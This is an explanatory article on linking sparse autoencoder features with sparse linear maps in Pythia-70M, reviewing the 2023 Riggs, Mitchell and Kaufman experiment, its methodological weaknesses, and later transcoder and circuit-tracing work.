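# Linking sparse autoencoder features with sparse linear maps: the 2023 experiment by Riggs, Mitchell and Kaufman, and what followed

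## The problem of connecting features, and how the 2023 experiment was set up

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a neural network's internal workings turn its input into its output. By 2023 researchers could break the internal state of a language model into thousands of "features", many with a meaning that a person can recognise, such as one that is active on apostrophes and another that is active on the word "the". A further problem was how the model gets from the features at one point in the network to the features at a later point. Riggs, Mitchell and Kaufman (2023) tried a simple answer on a small model, writing each later feature as a short weighted sum of earlier ones. They posted the work, *Finding Sparse Linear Connections between Features in LLMs*, on the forums LessWrong and the Alignment Forum on 9 December 2023.

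### The residual stream and the MLP

A transformer, the usual kind of language model, splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a vector, a list of numbers, for each token position. This vector, called the residual stream, starts as an encoding of the token. Each layer reads from it and adds the result of its computation back in, so at any depth the stream is the sum of the original encoding and the outputs of all earlier layers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the stream as a communication channel that does no processing of its own.

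Two kinds of block do the processing. Attention blocks move information from one token position to another, while MLP (multilayer perceptron) blocks work on one position at a time. In an MLP block, a first matrix turns the position's vector into a wider hidden layer of "neurons", a nonlinear function acts on each neuron, and a second matrix brings the result back to the width of the stream. The nonlinear function lets a neuron stay inactive until the right combination of inputs is present. Without it, the two matrices would be equivalent to a single matrix, and the block could only compute weighted sums.

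Elhage and colleagues left MLPs out of most of their analysis and reported much less success in understanding them than in understanding attention. One reason MLPs are hard to understand is that single neurons are often polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) mentions a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. The leading explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons. It does this by giving each feature its own direction in activation space and relying on only a few features being active at once.

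### Sparse autoencoders

If superposition is right, the thing to look for is a large set of directions such that a few of them, suitably weighted, add up to any given activation vector. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) searches for such a set. It is a small network with one hidden layer, which researchers train on recorded activations while leaving the language model itself alone. In the version that Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, used, it has two steps:

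- Encoder: c = ReLU(Mx + b)
- Decoder: x̂ = Mᵀc

Here x is the activation vector, which has 512 entries in the residual stream of the model Pythia-70M. The matrix M has one row per feature, and b is a vector of constants called biases. The vector c holds the feature activations, which are never negative because ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The decoder multiplies each feature direction by its activation and adds the results to get x̂, which should be close to x.

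Training minimises ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖c‖₁. The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second is an L1 penalty, the sum of the absolute values of the activations, times a constant λ that sets how much sparsity matters. The aim is to keep L0, the number of active features on a token, low, but L0 changes in jumps and has no useful gradient, so training uses L1 instead. The gradient of the L1 penalty is as large for an activation of 0.01 as for an activation of 10, so features that contribute little to the reconstruction go all the way to zero. Cunningham and colleagues also fix the length of each feature direction, since otherwise the autoencoder could lower the penalty without becoming sparser, by making the directions longer and the activations smaller.

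The reconstruction is imperfect. When Cunningham and colleagues replaced the residual stream at layer 2 of Pythia-70M with the SAE's version of it, the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, rose from 25 to 40. Anything built on SAE features inherits this kind of error.

### Why a list of features is not an explanation

Even if the SAEs worked perfectly and every feature at every layer had a clear label, we would know what the model represents at each layer but not how it computes those representations. Bricken and colleagues call decomposition "just the beginning" of the work for this reason. Farnik, Lawson and colleagues later argued in *Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) that SAE training encourages only the activations to be sparse, so there is no reason to expect the computation between two sets of features to be sparse as well.

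Sparsity makes a computation readable. The later post *Sparsely-connected Cross-layer Transcoders* compares this to programming, where a Python function with ten inputs is easier to understand than one with ten thousand. According to the same post, each feature in an ordinary SAE tends to be slightly sensitive to a long tail of earlier features, and one can't ignore these weak influences because they can add up to a large effect.

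Readable endpoints don't guarantee a meaningful link either. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, a 2026 note from Anthropic, gives an example from a one-layer transformer. On the direct path from the token "IN" to the model's predictions, the largest weight is to the continuation "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training text. This link is noise, a by-product of squeezing too many connections through a narrow residual stream.

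Cunningham and colleagues, whose three equal first authors included Riggs, had already tried one way of linking features. They took a late feature that predicts a closing parenthesis and picked 20 contexts in which it was at least half as active as its maximum. For each feature in the previous layer, they reran the model with that feature removed, then ranked the features by how much the target's activation dropped. Repeating the procedure on the top-ranked features traces a tree of causes back through the layers. This provides causal evidence, but it requires a separate intervention for every candidate feature and produces a ranking on 20 chosen contexts, not a rule for computing the target. As future work, the paper proposed a view of language models "under which causal dependencies are sparse". Bricken and colleagues listed a similar idea among possible refinements of SAEs that October.

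### One MLP, two sets of features

The 2023 experiment went after the rule directly. SAEs find features by stochastic gradient descent, the standard method of training a network by many small corrections, and the authors asked why the same method should not find the connections too. Their ideal was an output feature that one could write as

0.8 × "however" + 0.6 × "but"

where the words in quotation marks stand for input features active on those words. This was an illustration and not a finding, but it shows what they were after. If the "however" feature is active at 5 on some token and the "but" feature is silent, the formula predicts 4 for the output feature. If only "but" is active at 5, it predicts 3. Nothing else in the model matters for this feature, and a reader can see at a glance that it responds to words of contrast.

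The experiment used Pythia-70m-deduped, the smallest size in a suite of models that Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues released for research (*Pythia*, 2023). The model has 6 layers and a residual stream 512 dimensions wide. "Deduped" means that it was trained on a copy of the Pile, a large English-language text collection, with near-duplicate documents removed.

In each layer studied, one SAE supplied a set of features F1 from the residual stream before the MLP, and another supplied a set F2 from the MLP's output. The fits covered layers 1 to 5, counting from 0. In Pythia, attention and the MLP run in parallel on the same vector, so no attention step from the same layer comes between F1 and F2. This makes the setup cleaner than in the more traditional design, where attention writes to the stream first and the MLP then reads the updated version. An MLP also works on one position at a time,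 so a map from F1 to F2 needs no information from other tokens.

F1 and F2 therefore lie on either side of a single MLP. The experiment did not link one layer to the next. For that the authors had a plan, which they wrote as

R(next layer) = R + W₁ · MLP_out + W₂ · Attn_out

with R for the features of the residual stream. They did not carry it out. As a statement about vectors the equation (without the two matrices) is simply how Pythia works, because each layer adds its two outputs to the stream. As a statement about features it is a conjecture. The next layer's SAE has its own dictionary of features, so even the first term, R carried over unchanged, would need a map of its own unless the two dictionaries happened to agree. Attention is harder still, because it draws on earlier positions. Riggs's own arithmetic was that with 200 tokens and about 20 active features on each, attention at the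 last position has 4,000 active features to draw on. An appendix to the post did fit attention's output features, but only from the 20 or so at the current position, and the authors never joined the pieces together.

### What W maps to what

The simplest candidate for the link is F2 = W · F1, where W is a matrix. One commenter on the post took W to be a map from the model's 512-dimensional activation space to itself, and objected that a sparsity penalty would then make no sense. The objection would be correct for such a map. Elhage and colleagues point out that the residual stream has no privileged basis, so one could rotate it, adjust every matrix that reads from or writes to it, and leave the model's behaviour unchanged. A zero in the map's matrix would therefore have no particular meaning.

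But W maps features to features, with one column for each feature in F1 and one row for each in F2. A row holds the weights that combine the input features into one output feature, and a column shows how much one input feature contributes to each output feature. If most entries in a row are near zero, that output feature depends mainly on a few input features.

On any single token, the sum has at most 20 or so terms, because only that many input features are active. With a dense W, however, those terms would change from token to token, so they would give no fixed description of the output feature across a whole corpus. Sparse weights give a single list of input features that holds for every input.

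### Four candidate maps, and the path they stand in for

An MLP is nonlinear, so there was no reason to expect a weighted sum to suffice. The authors compared four maps, with x for the activations of F1 and y for the prediction of F2:

- Linear: y = Wx
- Linear with a cut-off: y = ReLU(Wx)
- Small network: y = W₂ReLU(W₁x)
- Small network with a cut-off: y = ReLU(W₂ReLU(W₁x))

The cut-off only removes negative predictions, which an SAE feature could never match anyway. The hidden layer is a bigger change, because it lets the map respond to combinations of inputs. In this first round the only training target was the mean squared error (MSE) between predicted and actual F2. The cut-offs made little difference, so the authors carried on with the plain linear map and the plain small network. (The post calls the latter an "MLP", which invites confusion with the MLP inside the model.)

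All four maps lack bias terms, because adding them had not lowered the loss. Without biases, doubling every input doubles the output, so none of the four can keep a feature inactive until its inputs pass a fixed threshold, as an SAE's encoder can with its bias b.

None of these maps is the route that the model and the SAEs actually take from F1 to F2. That route runs through the first SAE's decoder, then the MLP's first matrix, then its nonlinearity (GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU), then the MLP's second matrix, the second SAE's encoder and a final ReLU. Neighbouring matrices multiply together, so the whole thing shortens to

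F2 = ReLU(B · GELU(A · F1))

leaving out biases and the rescaling of the stream known as layer normalisation. This has almost the same form as the fourth map. And nobody needs to train A and B, since they are products of weights that already exist.

The experiment fitted W because the exact formula is no easier to read than the MLP itself. In that formula, every output feature depends on the MLP's hidden neurons, the polysemantic units that SAEs were meant to replace. There are typically four times as many of these neurons as the residual stream has dimensions. The experiment gave up exactness in the hope of bypassing them. Farnik and colleagues later kept the exact path from decoder through MLP to encoder and changed the SAEs instead.

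Even the exact formula would predict F2 with a small error, because the model computes its MLP output from the full residual stream, while F1 contains only what the first SAE captured. Riggs was aware of the general problem and asked readers whether "estimating an estimate" in this way would add variance. A fitted weight records that two features go together in the data in a way that helps prediction, which is why Riggs described the work as correlational.

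### Making the map sparse

In the second round the authors added a penalty on the weights:

Loss = MSE + α · L1(weights)

The L1 penalty on the entries of W (or of W₁ and W₂) limits the total number of links, just as the L1 penalty on an SAE's activations limits how many features are active on a token.

The constant α controls the trade-off between accuracy and sparsity. Riggs, Mitchell and Kaufman tried six values, 1e-7, 1e-5, 1e-3, 0.1, 10 and 100, and plotted the error against the size of the weights. For both the linear map and the small network, the elbow, the point past which more sparsity starts to reduce accuracy a lot, was at 1e-3. The error there was slightly higher than Riggs wanted, so later runs used 8e-4. Most of the values were a hundredfold apart, so the sweep located the elbow only roughly. The task for the sparse linear maps was also easier than the first round suggests,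 because the researchers retrained these maps only on the output features that a linear map had already fitted well, which were most of the output features.

Using a single α for every layer can make the weights much sparser in one layer than in another, because squared error grows with the square of the activation vectors' length and the weight penalty does not. In layer 1 the typical length was 7 in the residual stream and 4 in the MLP's output; in layer 5 it was 16 and 54. Riggs rescaled the error to compensate, left the weight penalty unchanged, and asked readers how people normally handle this.

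Kaufman had the idea of learning sparse connections, and Jannik Brinkmann had trained the SAEs. Riggs, who wrote up the results and wanted them out by the end of the week, called them "mostly a 'go fast & get results' set of experiments" with many arbitrary choices. One early commenter asked what the L0 of each autoencoder was, how well the model still predicted text with the autoencoders and the linear map in place, and whether the losses came from held-out text.

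## What the sparse linear maps found, and where they failed

The small network fitted better than the linear map on average across all features. Riggs and colleagues then compared the two maps on each output feature in F2. They subtracted the small network's squared error from the linear map's and rescaled the difference by the size of the activation vectors in that layer. If the result was below 0.001, they counted the feature as one that a linear map can represent.

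Most features passed. Many of the worst failures were outlier features, which have very high activations, typically on the first couple of tokens of a text and on its first full stop or line break.

| Layer | Features with a gap below 0.001 | Largest gap | Fifth-largest gap | Outlier features among the five largest gaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 78% | 0.1401 | 0.0125 | 2 |
| 2 | 96% | 0.3370 | 0.1069 | 4 |
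| 3 | 97% | 0.0456 | 0.0069 | 2 |
| 4 | 98% | 0.0529 | 0.0099 | 2 |
| 5 | 99.1% | 1.5555 | 0.0038 | none typical |

Some gaps were slightly negative, which means the linear map did better. Riggs attributed these to noise, which is plausible. SAE activations are never negative, so a ReLU can pass them through unchanged, and so a small network with a wide enough hidden layer can copy any linear map exactly. If the network does worse overall, it wasn't trained well enough.

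Layer 5 had the highest pass rate, yet the small network's average advantage was especially large there and in layer 2. The table shows that a single feature accounts for most of the advantage in layer 5. Its gap was 1.5555, and the next largest was 0.0116. If the dictionary had 3,000 features, that feature alone would add about 0.0005 to the average gap.

Layer 5 also had much larger absolute errors, 0.059 compared with 0.0038 in layer 4. But its MLP output vectors were about four times as long, which alone would make squared errors about 16 times as large.

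### Two short sums

The authors then trained the sparse linear map on the features that had passed. One result in layer 1 was

OF30 = 0.26 × IF2797 + 0.23 × IF259 + 0.10 × IF946

where OF stands for an output feature and IF for an input feature. The three input features are active on the words "former", "old" and "young", in that order. In one of the authors' examples the "former" feature had an activation of 9.4, which contributes 0.26 × 9.4, or about 2.4, to the output. The same activation would contribute about 2.2 through "old" and 0.9 through "young". The output feature was indeed active on all three words, and about half as strongly on "young" as on the other two.

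Riggs and colleagues describe this as a weighted logical OR. A sum differs from a strict OR because it grows further when a second input becomes active, but the difference hardly matters here, since one token cannot be both "former" and "old".

That convenience is also a reason for caution about what a linear fit shows. Suppose that exactly one input feature were active on each token, always at the same strength. A linear map could then match the MLP perfectly, however nonlinear the MLP was, because the weight for each input feature could be set to give the required output. Real SAE features don't meet these conditions, since about 20 are active at once and at varying strengths. But the closer the input features are to detectors of single words, the less a good linear fit reveals about the MLP.

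The second example, also from layer 1, has a negative weight:

OF505 = 0.68 × IF3021 − 0.21 × IF729

Both input features are active on words like "said", but feature 729 is active only when a quotation comes shortly before the word. When the authors deleted the quotation marks from one context, the feature's activation on "says" fell by 5.1, to zero. The output feature was active on "said" only where no quotation came before it. The authors read the formula as "A and not B", much as removing the yellow fruits from all fruits leaves the non-yellow ones.

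The arithmetic only partly supports this reading. If both inputs are active at 5, the output is 3.4 − 1.05 = 2.35, still well above zero. To cancel the first input completely, the second must be about 3.2 times as large (0.68 ÷ 0.21). In the "says" example, an activation of 5.1 subtracts about 1.1, enough to cancel a first input of up to about 1.6.

A simpler explanation may be that the first term alone gives most of the output feature's behaviour, and the subtraction only removes the exceptions. The authors label feature 3021 as "said" in many contexts, but they also report that the words it picks out almost never follow a quotation. Comparing the two inputs' activations on the same tokens would show whether this explanation is right.

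The coefficients are also only approximate. An L1 penalty pulls weights towards zero, so the fitted values tend to be smaller than those that would predict best. When two inputs usually occur together, the penalty can also favour one of them for reasons that have little to do with the model's computation.

Small leftover weights matter too, because a sum of two or three terms can leave out the long tail of weak links that *Sparsely-connected Cross-layer Transcoders* describes. If 20 inputs were active at 5 each, with weights of 0.01, they would together contribute 1.0 to an output feature, about 40% of the 2.4 that "former" contributes to OF30.

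### The features that the linear map missed

Half of the 20 worst features in layers 1 to 4 were outlier features. The five worst in layer 5 also had very high activations, but they were not typical outlier features. The first was strange even for an outlier feature, and the other four were active mostly on odd tokens. Riggs said that the last layer of a language model is often peculiar, and mentioned the blogger nostalgebraist's hypothesis that it works as an extension of the unembedding, the matrix that turns the final residual stream into scores for the next token.

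Riggs concluded from this pattern that the nonlinearly computed features are the outlier features, which help the model predict text but are little use for steering it (changing its behaviour by editing its activations). If that were right, a researcher looking for a feature related to deception could ignore the failures and work with the linear links.

The evidence for this is thin. Riggs, Mitchell and Kaufman inspected only the five worst features in each layer, but in layer 1, 22% of features were above the threshold. In a dictionary of 3,000 features, that would be 660, far more than the five they inspected.

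The ranking is also biased towards features with unusually large activations. Squared error depends on the size of the activations, as Riggs noted when explaining the high losses. A prediction that is 10% off has a squared error of 100 for an activation of 100, but only 0.25 for an activation of 5. Features with large activations would therefore tend to head the list even if the MLP computed every feature in an equally nonlinear way. Riggs, Mitchell and Kaufman rescaled the errors by layer, which doesn't remove this bias. Dividing each feature's error by that feature's variance would.

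### Looking inside the small network

The small network was the next simplest way to explain the features that a linear map could not fit. Riggs, Mitchell and Kaufman trained it with a sparsity penalty too, and looked first at W₂, the weights from its hidden layer to the output features.

The features with the largest gaps had many strong links. In layer 4, the median feature had 9 weights above 0.1, while the worst had 112, along with many large negative weights. A list of 112 terms would be hard to read even if each term were a word, and here each is a hidden unit whose meaning nobody knows in advance.

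Riggs, Mitchell and Kaufman looked at what activated the hidden units, as is done with SAE features. Riggs called the results for layer 3 "all pretty trash". Of 30 units, 1 was monosemantic, 8 were polysemantic, 8 had to do with outliers and 11 were basically dead (almost never active). These counts add up to 28, not 30. The approach had reintroduced unreadable units between two sets of readable features.

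In layer 1, by contrast, a surprisingly high share of the hidden units, about 80%, were monosemantic. Layer 1 also had the most features that failed the linear test, so the small network was easiest to interpret where it was most useful. The authors did not follow this up.

They tried instead to make the hidden units readable in the way that had worked for the language model's own activations, by penalising activity. Under the heading "SAEs on SAEs" they trained the small network with

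Loss = MSE + α · (L1(weights) + L1(hidden activations))

and chose α = 4e-4 as a compromise. In layer 1 about 25 hidden units were then active on a token, out of some 3,000. The penalty did change what the units responded to. In layers 3, 4 and 5, the 30 most strongly active hidden units of the earlier network had all been outlier units, and in the new one only 10% were. Riggs's explanation was that outlier features are all active on the same few tokens, so the network can lower the penalty by merging the units that serve them. But the units were not significantly more monosemantic than before.

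Riggs suspected that the lack of a bias term was to blame. The suspicion makes sense, because without a bias the hidden layer can do less than it seems. Its inputs are never negative, so a unit with only positive weights never falls below zero and just computes a weighted sum. It can become nonlinear only when negative weights outweigh positive ones. A bias would allow thresholds, as in Riggs's hypothetical unit

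h = ReLU(2.1 × f₁ + 1.5 × f₂ − 4)

If f₁ and f₂ are both 1.5, the weighted inputs come to 5.4 and the unit's activation is 1.4. Either input alone at 1.5 leaves the unit inactive, so it behaves like an AND. If the inputs usually have activations of 3 or more, either one is enough to activate the unit, so it behaves like an OR. To tell which logical rule the unit follows, one therefore needs to know how strongly each input is typically active and which inputs occur together, as well as the weights. Riggs saw this and asked readers for a good way to find clusters of features that are active together, since plotting them becomes impractical beyond three.

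Another attempt was to shrink the hidden layer, since a few hidden units might be enough if only a few features need nonlinear treatment. The error went up, which was almost inevitable because the smaller layer still had to carry the information needed to predict every output feature, including the linear ones. A linear map with a small nonlinear network added to it would have been a fairer test of how much nonlinearity is needed.

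### What a gap of 0.001 measures

The post's headline result is its pass rates of 78% to 99.1%. These come from the first round of fits, before Riggs, Mitchell and Kaufman added any penalty on the weights. The linear maps could use every input feature, so the pass rates do not show that nearly all output features are short sums. The post gives a few examples of short sums and a curve of error against weight size, but no count of how many features a short sum can predict well.

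A more serious problem is that the gap compares two fits without showing that either is good. If the linear map and the small network predict a feature equally badly, the gap is zero and the feature passes.

Rarely active features can pass in this way. For example, ignoring the rescaling, a feature might have an activation of 3 on one token in 10,000 and zero on the rest. A map that always predicts zero is wrong only on that one token, where its squared error is 9, so its mean squared error is 0.0009. No alternative can have an error below zero, so the gap cannot exceed 0.0009. The feature counts as linear even though the map has learned nothing about it. SAE features are sparse by design, so this could affect many of them, depending on how often each is active and on the rescaling.

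The rescaling may have inflated the figures in some layers. Outlier features with huge activations can make a layer's vectors longer on average, and dividing by a larger number shrinks the gaps for all the ordinary features. The steady rise in the pass rate from layer 1 to layer 5 is therefore weak evidence that later MLPs are more linear.

This helps explain an odd result in the post's appendix. The fits of attention's output features used only the input features at the current position, so they should have worked badly. Yet many features seemed linearly predictable, and Riggs took this to mean that "attention isn't really doing attention for a lot of features".

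That could be true of some features. An attention head that attends mainly to its own position applies a roughly linear map to the vector there, which a linear fit would capture. But a feature that depends entirely on earlier tokens would also pass, because neither map has access to those tokens and both would fail by about the same amount. The absolute errors would distinguish the two cases. Riggs, who had not rescaled the losses, called the finding weird and advised ignoring layer 4, where most of the features were dead.

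Riggs called the 0.001 threshold "sort of arbitrary" and suggested a better way to choose it. He proposed adding increasing amounts of noise to a layer's activations and setting the threshold at the most the model could tolerate before its predictions noticeably worsened. This would tie the threshold to the quality of the model's predictions. It would also partly account for many small errors adding up, since the noise would affect all the features at once. It would not by itself solve the problem of rare features, which can matter a great deal on the few tokens where they are active.

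The early commenter's questions concerned the same weaknesses. The commenter was unsure what the difference in loss meant, and asked whether it compared the error when a feature was on with the error when it was off. It did not, but measuring error only when a feature is on would have shown the rare feature's error in the illustration to be 9 rather than 0.0009.

The same person's excitement about the work depended on two of the missing numbers, the autoencoders' L0 and the model's next-token loss. L0 matters because an SAE with too many or too few active features tends to mix several concepts into one feature, and a link between such features explains little. The post gives only a rough figure of 20 active features per token. Next-token loss would test the linear map more directly, by showing how much worse the model predicts text when the map's prediction, translated back into an activation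 vector, replaces the MLP's output. The post doesn't report this measurement.

The question about held-out text matters because each output feature has at least 3,000 input weights, going by the feature numbers in the examples. If a feature is active on only five tokens of the training text, with 20 inputs active on each, the map has up to 100 weights to match five values. It could match them almost perfectly even if those weights don't predict the feature on new text.

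Another suggestion was to pick an input where removing the MLP's output makes the model's prediction wrong, and to compare the features that the SAE and the linear map assign to it. If the map succeeded on such an input, that would show it had captured something the model needs. Riggs did reply to the question about the shape of W.

The linearity finding may still be true. Farnik and colleagues later found by a different method that single links between features are mostly linear. But the 2023 figures fit a wide range of outcomes, from short sums that predict most features accurately to linear maps that merely fail on the same tokens as the method they were compared with.

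### From correlation to cause

Even if a sparse map made excellent predictions on new text, the model might not use the links in it. Two features can be active together because one produces the other or because both depend on the same word.

*Preliminary results on building graphs from SAEs*, a later study, also uses regression with an L1 penalty, but between features within a single layer. It adds controls for chance that the 2023 experiment lacked. It first screens candidate pairs by correlation, with a statistical correction that limits the share of false discoveries, and then uses repeated runs and null trials to guard against accidents of the dataset. Even with these controls, the results show which features depend on each other statistically, not which ones cause which.

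The authors already had a method they could have used for a causal test. For the examples in layer 1, they removed an input feature and measured how the model's next-token predictions changed. Removing the "former" feature lowered the score for "Soviet" as the next word by 5.5 logits (logits are the model's scores for candidate tokens before it converts them into probabilities). This is good evidence that the model uses the "former" feature, but it does not show that the effect passes through OF30, because every later block can also read the feature from the residual stream.

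Measuring OF30 itself after the same removal would have tested the link. If the formula describes what the model does, removing a "former" activation of 9.4 should lower OF30 by about 2.4. Riggs named causal interventions like this, along with gradients, as the next step.

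## Transcoders: reading the links from trained weights

*Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024) used gradients to link SAE features in Pythia-70M, the model size that Riggs and colleagues had studied. A gradient measures how much one quantity changes when another changes slightly, so researchers can use it to estimate the effect of an intervention without carrying it out. The team trained SAEs on the attention outputs, the MLP outputs and the residual stream of every layer.

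One of the tasks Marks and colleagues studied was subject–verb agreement. The inputs came in pairs such as "The teacher" and "The teachers", and the output was the difference between the model's log-probabilities for "are" and "is". The simplest gradient estimate of a feature's effect is the change in its activation between the two inputs, multiplied by the gradient of the output with respect to that activation. Marks and colleagues used a more accurate variant that combines the gradients at ten points between the two activations. They estimated the links between features in a similar way, averaged them over examples, and kept those above a threshold. Cunningham and colleagues had needed a separate run of the model for every candidate feature, whereas the simplest gradient estimate covers all features with two forward passes and one backward pass.

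Fewer than 100 features and error terms accounted for most of the model's performance on agreement, while it took about 1,500 neurons to account for half. (An error term is the part of an activation vector that an SAE fails to rebuild. Each one is a whole vector, so counting it as a single unit flatters the features.)

These links are causal, at least approximately, but they hold only for the inputs used to calculate them. The gradient through an MLP depends on the state of its hidden neurons, which changes from input to input. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, illustrate the problem with a feature for Polish surnames. Suppose we intervene on one sentence and find that this feature, which comes before the MLP, helps activate a feature after it. In another sentence, an English surname might help activate the same later feature. In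 other sentences, the Polish-surname feature might be active while the later feature is not. We can average over many sentences to get a single number, but we can't tell from it how much the link matters in any one sentence.

The 2023 matrix W gave one list of links for all inputs, but those links came from correlations. Dunefsky and colleagues wanted links that were equally general and followed from the computation itself.

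### A sparse layer in place of the MLP

Their solution was to replace the MLP with something easier to read. A transcoder is a wide network with one hidden layer, which researchers train to reproduce an MLP's output from its input:

- Encoder: z = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)
- Decoder: TC(x) = W_dec z + b_dec

Here x is the vector that enters the MLP, z holds the feature activations, and TC(x) is the prediction of the MLP's output. Training minimises

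‖MLP(x) − TC(x)‖² + λ‖z‖₁

This is the SAE's loss with a different target, the MLP's output in place of the vector that came in.

Each feature's encoder vector, a row of W_enc, determines when the feature is active. The feature adds its decoder vector, a column of W_dec, to the residual stream in proportion to its activation. The step across the MLP now takes place inside each feature, and its only nonlinearity is one ReLU.

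What remains between a feature in one layer and a feature in a later layer is the residual stream, and the stream only adds. The later feature takes the dot product of its encoder vector with the stream, so the earlier feature's direct contribution to it on the same token is

(activation of the earlier feature) × (its decoder vector · the later feature's encoder vector)

The first factor depends on the input. The second factor, the link, is a single number computed from the trained weights, and it is the same for every input.

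In a simplified example without layer normalisation, the residual stream has two dimensions. Features A and B in an early layer have the decoder vectors (2, 1) and (0, 1). Feature C in a later layer has the encoder vector (0.5, −0.2) and a bias of −0.5. The link from A to C is 2 × 0.5 + 1 × (−0.2) = 0.8, and the link from B to C is −0.2. If A is active at 3 and B at 4, they contribute 2.4 and −0.8, and adding the bias gives C an activation of 1.1. If A is active at 1 and B is still at 4, the total is 0.8 − 0.8 − 0.5 = −0.5, and C stays inactive. The links are 0.8 and −0.2 in both cases.

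This is the kind of weighted sum that Riggs and colleagues wanted, with the threshold their maps lacked, and it needs no regression between two sets of features. They had to fit W because a whole MLP lay between F1 and F2. Each transcoder is instead trained to approximate one MLP, and the links can be read from the trained weights.

There is still error, but it now comes from the transcoders, because the formula describes the real model only as well as each transcoder approximates its MLP. The formula also covers only the direct path on a single token. For information that arrives from other tokens, Dunefsky and colleagues use a similar product that includes the weights of the attention head. They take the attention pattern (how strongly the head attends to each token) as given and do not explain what produces it.

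A special case of the formula, the dot product of a feature's encoder vector with each token's embedding, helps label the feature by showing which tokens would activate it directly. For one feature in the first layer of GPT-2 small, the highest-scoring tokens were "oglu", "owsky", "zyk", "chenko" and "kowski", mostly the endings of Polish and other European surnames.

### Are transcoder features any good?

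The links would be of little use if the transcoder features they connect were harder to understand than SAE features. To compare the two, Dunefsky and colleagues took 50 random features from a transcoder in layer 15 of Pythia-410M and 50 from an SAE trained on the same MLP's inputs. They shuffled the features and judged each one from the texts that activated it most, without knowing where it came from. They found 41 of the transcoder features and 38 of the SAE features interpretable. They could make no sense of 1 transcoder feature and 4 SAE features, and were unsure about the rest.

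With 50 features on each side, a difference of three means little. The features differed more in kind. Of the interpretable ones, 16 from the SAE seemed to respond to a single token whatever its context, compared with 6 from the transcoder.

The researchers tested fidelity by measuring the language model's next-token loss with the substitute in place, which the 2023 post had not done. On GPT-2 small, Pythia-410M and Pythia-1.4B, transcoders did at least as well as SAEs trained on the MLP's output with a similar number of active features. The gap seemed to widen in the larger models. Transcoders also had the harder task, because they have to compute the MLP's output from its input, while an SAE receives that output and only has to compress it. However, the researchers tuned the learning rate on transcoders and used it for both, so better-tuned SAEs might have caught up.

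They also tested the links in "blind" case studies, trying to work out what a feature does without reading any text that activates it. They could refer to a text only by its number, but could use weights and activations freely. In one study, of feature 355 in layer 8 of GPT-2 small, they picked a text and found that the strongest contributions from the current token came from first-layer features for semicolons. The contributions from earlier tokens, through attention, came from features for an opening parenthesis, for years such as 1973 and 1971, and for something in layer 6 that they had not yet identified.

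The weights showed that the layer-6 feature was a general surname feature. Among the strongest links into it were one from a first-layer feature for Eastern European surnames and one from a first-layer feature for English surnames such as "Burnett" and "Hawkins". This answered the question about Polish and English surnames, which could not have been answered from any single sentence.

The researchers guessed that feature 355 responds to semicolons inside citations. They then looked at the texts and found examples such as "(Poeck, 1969; Rinn, 1984)". The test was not fully blind, because first-layer features often represent single tokens, which reveals much of the text. The researchers therefore ran several more studies in which they could not use first-layer activations.

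### A resemblance to "SAEs on SAEs"

A transcoder resembles the "SAEs on SAEs" trial of 2023 in that both replace the MLP with a sparsely active hidden layer, trained with much the same loss. But the 2023 network mapped SAE features to SAE features, so its hidden units were a third set of things to interpret. A transcoder maps the MLP's dense input to a dense output, so its hidden units are the features and it needs no other dictionary. It also has biases, which the 2023 network lacked.

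Transcoders resemble the 2023 experiment but are not known to derive from it. Dunefsky and colleagues credit the idea to Adly Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic, who called it "predicting future activations" in a January 2024 note, and to Li, Marks and Mueller, who called it an "MLP stretcher" in a code repository. The transcoder paper cites the SAE paper that Riggs co-wrote with Cunningham, but not the post by Riggs and colleagues.

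A later experiment suggests that the dense vectors matter. Kaneko, Niwa and Baldwin (2026), in *Sparse-to-Sparse Feature Learning for Cross-Layer Analysis and Steering*, train the features of each layer to predict those of the next. Their method turns a layer's features into a dense vector first, and then applies the next layer's encoder to it. As a control, they trained a matrix that goes straight from one set of features to the other, which is close to what the 2023 experiment did. (They do not cite the post either.)

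| Averages over eight models | Direct matrix | Route through dense vectors |
|---|---|---|
| Share of a feature's total link weight in its five strongest links | 77% | 54% |
| Variance in the next layer's feature scores that a linear fit explains | 31% | 59% |
| Change in the model's predictions when the substitute is in place (KL divergence) | 0.185 | 0.048 |

The direct matrix had by far the most concentrated links, but it was worse on both other measures. Its 31% was no better than the 32% that Kaneko and colleagues got by carrying the residual stream forward unchanged. Links can evidently be few and strong and still describe the model badly. One important difference from the 2023 setup is that the control let the earlier layer's features change along with the matrix, while Riggs, Mitchell and Kaufman kept their SAEs fixed.

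### Cross-layer transcoders and attribution graphs

When each layer has its own transcoder, a concept that persists through the model appears as a chain of nearly identical features. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) found a path of length seven made up entirely of Copenhagen features on the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:". Their solution, developed at Anthropic, was the cross-layer transcoder (CLT). A CLT feature reads the residual stream at one layer and has a separate decoder vector for the MLP output of that layer and of every later one. The predicted output of an MLP is the sum of what all features up to that layer write to it. With the CLT, the Copenhagen chain collapsed into features in layer 1, and the average path from prompt to output shortened from 3.7 steps to 2.3.

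Because of this shortcut, a CLT would not show it if Copenhagen and Denmark features in the real model reinforced each other from layer to layer. CLTs also need a lot of compute, because each layer needs its own decoder, as does every pair of an earlier and a later layer. A 36-layer model needs 666 decoders. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), gives a figure of about 3,844 hours on H100 processors for the 9-billion-parameter model Gemma 2.

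Ameisen and colleagues trained CLTs on a small 18-layer model and on Claude 3.5 Haiku. When they replaced every MLP in the small model with the largest CLT, which had 10 million features, the most likely next token stayed the same on 50% of prompts. They sampled these prompts at random but kept only those where the original model predicted the correct token with less than 80% confidence, so the figure doesn't cover easy tokens or tokens the model gets wrong.

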